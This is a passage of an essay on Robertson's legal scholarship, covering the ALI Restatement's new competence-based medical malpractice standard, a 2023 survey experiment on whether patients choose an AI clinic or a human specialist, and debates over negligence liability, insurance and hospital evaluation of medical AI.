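Malpractice law makes doctors responsible for judging treatment. Robertson was an adviser to the American Law Institute's malpractice project and drafted a letter about it from a group of scholars in 2023. The institute's members approved the resulting Restatement in May 2024. Daniel Aaron, Robertson, Louise King and William Sage explained the Restatement to doctors in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (JAMA, 2025).

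In most negligence cases, a defendant can't win just by showing that others in the business do the same thing, because a whole industry can be careless. For most of the twentieth century, however, the standard of care for doctors was customary practice, so a doctor who followed it was not negligent. Jurors had to learn the custom from expert witnesses and could not decide for themselves that it was unreasonable. In *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, Peters (2024) traces the rule to the beliefs that lay jurors can't evaluate medicine and that doctors can be trusted to put patients ahead of their own income. In 2017, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a decision that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

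Section 5 of the Restatement replaces custom with the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. Custom is still evidence of competence, but it is no longer conclusive. *Malpractice* (epocrates, 2025) points out that a doctor can be competent without being above average, or even average. The Restatement also encourages courts to consider practice guidelines based on medical evidence.

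The difference matters when doctors know what they should do and most of them don't do it. For example, Peters reports that fifteen years after a major study showed that rigorous control of blood sugar reduces long-term complications, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year. Suppose a patient's doctor skips the tests and the patient develops kidney damage that better control would have prevented. Under a strict custom rule, the doctor can win by showing that most patients were getting the same care. Under section 5, the patient can call an expert to testify that doctors consider skipping the tests incompetent, however common it is, and the jury can find negligence.

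The new standard can also protect a doctor who adopts a well-supported treatment before most colleagues do. This departs from custom, but those colleagues may still consider the doctor competent.

Section 5 would do less about a mistake that the profession sincerely believes in. Peters criticizes the custom rule by recalling the surgeons who kept performing radical mastectomies for decades, so sure of the benefits that they prevented clinical trials. But if their peers were equally sure and regarded the operation as competent, section 5 would seem to protect those surgeons too. It closes the gap between what doctors do and what they think they should do, but still lets the profession decide what doctors should do.

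### Objections and reception

The fiercest opposition to the change came from the plaintiffs' side, where critics argued that the draft still gave custom too much weight. Peters, who advised the drafters, had expected defense lawyers to resist it. An early version had presumed that custom set the standard. The drafters removed that language in a compromise in January 2024, though the comments still describe prevailing practice as usually competent. Peters would have preferred to ask what a reasonable physician would do, as many states already did. He thinks the drafters probably avoided that wording because it might invite jurors to invent their own medical norms. In *Chapter 4.B.1*, UNLV's law school nonetheless describes section 5 as a "reasonable physician" standard, which blurs a distinction the drafters cared about.

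Peters addresses doctors' possible worry that jurors will now second-guess them by citing studies that compare verdicts with the opinions of independent medical reviewers. Patients win only about half of the cases that the reviewers think they should win, and 10 to 20 percent of those that the reviewers consider weak. That fits the reluctance to hold doctors liable that Robertson and Yokum saw in their 2012 experiment. These results make a surge in unjustified verdicts against doctors unlikely. But even under a better legal standard, injured patients may still lose if the jury gives the doctor the benefit of the doubt.

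Aaron, Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines vary in quality and that the Restatement leaves open what courts should do about it. A court that relies on a guideline is trusting the people who wrote it, who may have taken industry money too. Robertson's research on conflicts of interest gives little reason to think that disclosing the payments would be enough.

The Restatement doesn't change any state's law by itself, as Markus notes in *Less CYA… more EBM*. State courts and legislatures decide whether to follow it. The change would be small for some states. By Peters's count, 12 jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom by 2000, and nine others had endorsed a reasonable-physician standard. But Aaron, Robertson and their coauthors warn doctors that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

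The US Supreme Court has since cited the Restatement in *Chiles v. Salazar*, according to The ALI Adviser's *Torts*. That case was a free-speech challenge to Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, not a malpractice suit, so the citation draws some attention to the Restatement but does not make section 5 law anywhere.

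## Medical AI: how he came to it, what patients chose, and who should be liable

Patients who can't check a doctor's advice have the same problem with advice from a computer, and by 2019 Robertson had funding to study how they feel about relying on it. The earliest related work in his CV is a 2018 book chapter with Sarah Malanga, Jonathan Loe and Kenneth Ramos. "Who's Left out of Big Data?" examines how the collection and use of medical data neglect the people who most need the research. This problem also affects AI, because software trained on medical records learns little about people who have few of them.

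In 2019 Robertson became co-principal investigator on an NIH grant for "Perspectives of Diverse Patient Populations on AI and Big Data". In 2020 he wrote a short commentary with Jess Findley, Andrew Woods and Marvin Slepian on keeping patients at the center of machine learning in health care. All three also worked on the patient study that followed. That same year, he and Tara Sklar took up a similar question about telehealth, asking how to get older patients, their doctors and their insurers to adopt it. The CV gives this sequence but not his reasons for taking up AI.

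### The 2023 patient study

For *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), Robertson, Woods and four colleagues first interviewed 24 patients from clinics in Tucson, Arizona, in English or Spanish, between February and December 2020. In one hypothetical case, a patient feels tired and achy, and the family doctor wants a second opinion. The patient can see an oncologist, go to an AI lab that is more accurate than the oncologist, or pay $1,000 to do both. Most interviewees said they would see only the oncologist.

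Some patients doubted that a computer could fit a decision to their own situation, and some were confident that God would work through human doctors. Several, especially those who weren't White, described times when doctors had not listened to them or had treated them badly. Nearly all said they would rely heavily on their own doctor to decide whether to use AI, though most wanted to know about it. Twenty-four people from one city can't show how common these views are, but their answers gave the researchers ideas to test.

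The main experiment ran in January and February 2021 with 2,675 American adults supplied by the polling firm YouGov, including extra Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American respondents to allow comparisons between groups. Each respondent read a story in which a primary care doctor suspects either leukemia or sleep apnea and offers two ways to find out. The patient can see Dr. Williams, a human specialist, or go to Med-X, a clinic where a nurse takes the samples and an AI system does the whole analysis. Insurance will cover either option but not both, and the cost to the patient is the same.

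The researchers randomly varied eight features of the story, with two versions of each, which makes 256 possible stories. Every respondent counted in the test of every feature, so the researchers did not need a separate sample for each.

After weighting to match the US population, 52.9 percent chose the human specialist and 47.1 percent chose the AI clinic. Robertson and colleagues describe this as substantial resistance to AI. Woods calls such aversion to machines "robophobia", a word Robertson used in the title of a 2023 talk about the health risks of avoiding AI.

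The near-even split is weak evidence of a prejudice against machines, though. It averages over all the versions of the story, and about half of the respondents read nothing about whether the AI was more accurate than a specialist, so they had no particular reason to prefer it. The story also said that Med-X would add patients' data, with identifying details removed, to its system, and some people may have refused because of privacy concerns. Many of the people who read that the AI *was* more accurate still chose Dr. Williams, which is better evidence of prejudice.

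### What changed patients' choices

To measure the effect of each feature, the researchers dropped respondents who could not recall which disease they had read about or who said they had not understood the story. That left 2,472 people. The main analysis included 2,198 of them, and most of the rest were left out because they had not given their income.

| Feature of the story | Odds ratio for choosing AI | Statistically significant? |
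| --- | --- | --- |
| Studies prove the AI more accurate than specialists | 1.48 | Yes |
| A trained counselor at the AI clinic interviews the patient for 45 minutes | 1.27 | Yes |
| The doctor recommends the AI clinic to all patients and has appointments ready | 1.25 | Yes |
| The AI tailors its advice using 36 facts about the patient | 1.11 | No |
| Designers tested the AI to avoid racial bias | 1.10 | No |
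| Designers tested the AI to avoid financial bias | 1.10 | No |
| The suspected disease is sleep apnea, not leukemia | 0.98 | No |
| The doctor promises to explain the results and take them into account | 0.88 | No |

Suppose that 45 percent of patients would choose the AI clinic over the specialist without hearing about its accuracy. The odds are 45 to 55, or about 0.82. Hearing about its accuracy would multiply the odds by 1.48, to 1.21, or about 55 percent of patients. The counselor alone, or the doctor's nudge alone, would raise the share from 45 percent to about 51 percent. If the effects multiply, as the statistical model assumes, all three together would raise it to about 66 percent.

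The counselor is a person, so this feature added human contact to the AI clinic without changing the AI. Tailoring by the computer had a smaller estimated effect, but chance could explain the difference.

Reassurance about bias also had little effect on respondents. In the version on financial bias, they read that ties to drugmakers and insurers can bias doctors, and that the AI's designers had guarded against this. This information made no significant difference to their choices. Similarly, the disclosure letters in Robertson's 2021 field experiment did not make patients cancel their appointments.

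The last row surprised Robertson and colleagues most. They had expected people to accept AI more readily if their own doctor would explain the results and make the final decision. The estimated effect was slightly negative, and its margin of error makes a large benefit unlikely. But the doctor in the story promised to explain the results "from either clinic", which improved both options, so a patient who valued the promise had no obvious reason to switch to Med-X.

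### Differences between groups

Political conservatives were less likely to choose AI (odds ratio 0.65), as were people who considered religion important (0.64) and older respondents. Each step up a six-step education scale went with 10 percent higher odds of choosing AI. Each extra point of trust in AI companies, on a scale from −5 to 5, went with 29 percent higher odds, so two points went with a larger increase than proof of accuracy did. The researchers could not assign these traits at random, and people who trust AI companies may differ from others in many ways.

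Compared with White respondents, Black respondents were less likely to choose AI (odds ratio 0.73) and Native Americans were more likely to (1.37). These differences became significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much people trusted their providers, hospitals and AI companies. Before the adjustment, the odds ratios were 0.84 and 1.26, and chance could account for both. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the effects of structural racism may have left Black patients with a lasting distrust, but general distrust of medicine can't easily explain a difference between Black and White respondents who reported similar levels of trust. The researchers call the Native American result a puzzle and note that this was their smallest group.

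They also tested the eight features separately within each of the five groups. Proof of accuracy had a significant effect among White, Hispanic and Asian respondents, and the doctor's nudge had one among Hispanic and Asian respondents. Reassurance about financial bias seemed to persuade Native Americans (1.86). But with 40 such tests, one would expect about two significant results by chance, and the Native American finding, which comes from only 298 people, could easily be one of them.

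### Limits of the study

The survey's respondents were imagining a possible leukemia diagnosis, and people may not know what they would do if they really faced one. Robertson and colleagues speculate that real patients would follow their doctor's lead even more, in which case the survey understates the effect of the nudge. The researchers also made up the AI's accuracy and lack of bias for the survey's scenario. A real clinic would need evidence for such claims before using them to persuade patients.

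The survey was also done almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, when few respondents could have discussed a symptom with an AI system. This makes the 47.1 percent a poor guide to what patients would choose now. The effects of accuracy and of a doctor's recommendation probably hold up better, because there is no obvious reason people would have stopped caring about either.

The researchers departed from their preregistration, the plan they had published in advance. It excluded anyone who knew the disease through health care work, their own illness or the illness of someone close to them. There were 998 such people, twice as many for sleep apnea as for leukemia, and dropping them would have unbalanced the experiment and left some groups very small. The researchers kept them and adjusted for familiarity instead. They also published the original analysis, in which accuracy, the counselor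 and the nudge all remained significant, so the change does not seem to have produced the main results.

### Newer evidence on doctors and AI

The result about the doctor's promise seems harder to reconcile with a larger experiment by Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic where an AI system would diagnose their rash from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of possible visits and chose one visit from each pair. The visits varied randomly in six respects, including how well the AI performed, who had approved or certified it, and whether a clinician was present.

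People were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. Compared with an AI that performed worse than a general practitioner, one that performed as well raised the likelihood by 19.1 points, and one that outperformed a specialist raised it by 32.5. Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised it by 11.1 points.

The two experiments offered people different choices, so both findings can be right. In the 2023 study, people chose between an AI clinic and a human specialist, and their own doctor would explain the results of either. Those who most wanted a human could pick the specialist. In the 2026 experiment, every visit used AI and only some included a clinician, so people who wanted a human had to choose one of those. A clinician in the room during the visit is also a stronger form of involvement than a promise to discuss the results later.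 The 2026 result is more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to staff an AI service with clinicians.

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment that also tested what patients want to know about an AI device, had a similar result. Telling people that a health professional would oversee the device raised their intention to use it (odds ratio 1.47). Information about high performance (1.59) and regulatory approval (1.73) had somewhat larger estimated effects.

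Surveys outside the United States suggest a similar preference. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. The patients generally supported using AI but wanted physicians to lead the decisions. This was a convenience sample, so its breadth matters more than its exact percentages. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 studies in *Barriers and Facilitators to Patient Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They list reduced personal interaction among the main barriers, which fits the effect of the listening counselor. Only two of the studies were randomized controlled trials.

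Pairing a doctor with AI may lower patients' opinion of the doctor. TechTarget's *Physician AI use damages patient trust, perceived competence* describes an experiment in which 1,276 American adults considered physicians less competent and less trustworthy if they used AI, even for administrative work. Bracic and colleagues point out that AI could bring care to places with too few clinicians, but not if patients there insist on having a clinician present. They also doubt that clinicians can catch many of an AI system's errors, so a clinician's presence may reassure patients more than it protects them.

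### Negligence law and the AI companies

Robertson set out his general view of who should pay when AI causes an injury in "A Simple Solution to Regulate AI", a July 2023 article in The Hill. The torts blog post *With all this talk about "AI", where does Tort law fit in?* (2023) reproduces its main passages. AI executives were then asking for regulation, and Robertson worried that they "may write laws that actually leave us less safe". This worry resembles his concern about expert witnesses, because lawmakers who don't understand a technology would depend on advice from people who profit from it.

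Robertson preferred to rely on negligence law. When trains and then cars replaced horses, courts developed flexible rules that require anyone who creates a risk to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, without anyone having to list the dangers in advance. He thought this suited AI, which can cause harm in an almost limitless number of ways, and that legislators and regulators would be "slow and unimaginative". A company that expects to pay damages for its carelessness has a reason to look for risks and fix them before anyone is injured.

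Moving the question to court would not remove interested experts, because each side would hire its own. Blinded experts might help, but only if litigants used them.

A more serious objection is that the threat of a negligence suit may not make companies careful. The Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, which favors making AI companies pay for the harm they cause, argues that plaintiffs must prove that an established precaution would have prevented the injury. "Established" may be too strong, because a court in an ordinary negligence case can find a whole industry careless. But the plaintiff still has to identify a precaution and show that it would have worked, which is difficult when even the developers can't fully explain why the system made a mistake.

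Insurance can weaken the incentive further. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect AI companies to insure themselves against lawsuits, as other companies do against cyberattacks. Insurers can charge careful companies less only if they can tell which ones are careful, and cyber insurers mostly couldn't. They relied on questionnaires and often set premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security saved little on insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problem with many AI risks, because companies don't have to report most incidents and experts disagree about which safeguards work. They would rather start by requiring companies to report risks and incidents, as California did in a 2025 law.

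This objection applies to stricter forms of liability as well as to negligence, and Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can handle some risks, such as crashes of self-driving cars. But it undercuts Robertson's claim that negligence law gets companies to fix problems before anyone is hurt. Liability would still compensate some of the injured, and required reporting would give insurers and plaintiffs better evidence. Liability and regulation therefore work better together than Robertson suggests when he contrasts courts with slow regulators.

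In 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for comments on how to hold AI developers and users accountable. Robertson signed a joint reply from Cohen, Conley and colleagues, a group of researchers mostly at Boston University. According to Boston University's *Comments on AI Accountability*, he and Katharine Silbaugh advised on tort law and product liability, which can make a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it wasn't negligent. A joint comment is weaker evidence of his own position than an article under his name, but it shows that he was willing to work on public policy for AI as well as on lawsuits.

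### Hospitals and the missing evaluator

*New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (2026), a JAMA article Robertson wrote with Sofia Palmieri and Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, examines what hospitals should do about the AI they buy. It discusses guidance from the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of clinicians, companies and others. Under the guidance, each hospital should set up a committee to govern AI, test systems on its own patients' data before using them, and keep checking them afterward for errors, bias and declining performance.

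Palmieri and colleagues doubt that many hospitals can do this. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and a small hospital will probably buy a finished product and trust the vendor. Among hospitals that used AI, 61 percent had tested its accuracy on their own data, but only 44 percent had tested it for bias.

The guidance also calls for hospitals to notify patients, where appropriate, when AI directly affects their care, and to get their consent where relevant. Palmieri and colleagues point out that surgeons don't ask for consent to each scalpel, and they wonder what patients would make of a notice on every radiology report. The 2023 patient study, which they cite, gives some support to both sides. Most of the Tucson patients wanted to know about the use of AI, but the survey suggests that many would turn it down even if it were more accurate.

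The Joint Commission had not made the guidance a condition of accreditation when the article appeared, so the guidance would have its effect mainly through negligence law. Courts can treat guidance from a reputable body as evidence of reasonable care, much as the malpractice Restatement encourages them to do with clinical guidelines. If a hospital installs an AI system without testing it and the system misses a patient's tumor, the patient's lawyer could cite the guidance to argue that a careful hospital would have tested it. The doctor could also cite it to argue that testing was the hospital's job. A small hospital that could not afford the tests would be vulnerable to these arguments, though a court might take its resources into account.

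Written guidance partly answers the objection about proof because it gives the plaintiff a recognized precaution to point to, which the victim of a new kind of AI accident may not have. The plaintiff would still have to show that testing would have revealed the fault.

Palmieri and colleagues also ask why thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same evaluation. States license doctors, so hospitals don't have to assess each doctor's competence from scratch, but no comparable agency exists for AI. The FDA has concentrated on systems that work without a physician, and it would need a much larger budget to cover the rest. The Coalition for Health AI has proposed that private laboratories do the testing. The Biden administration was sympathetic to the idea, but the Trump administration opposed it. Critics fear that a coalition with so many industry members would favor the dominant vendors.

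The article is more hopeful about a central evaluator than Robertson's 2023 criticism of regulators would suggest. The two positions are compatible, since doctors need a license and can still be sued for negligence. There is a good practical case for the later view. A hospital without the staff to test a system can't easily judge it, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't provide that staff. Patients may also find national approval more convincing. In the rash experiment, certification by the local hospital added 7.8 points, compared with 11.1 for FDA approval. Local tests would still be necessary, because a system that works well in one hospital may do worse with another's patients.

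If these cases go to trial, jurors may have to decide whether a doctor should have followed the AI or overruled it. Robertson has the methods to study how they would decide from his earlier jury research, but as of mid-2025 his CV listed no jury experiment about AI.
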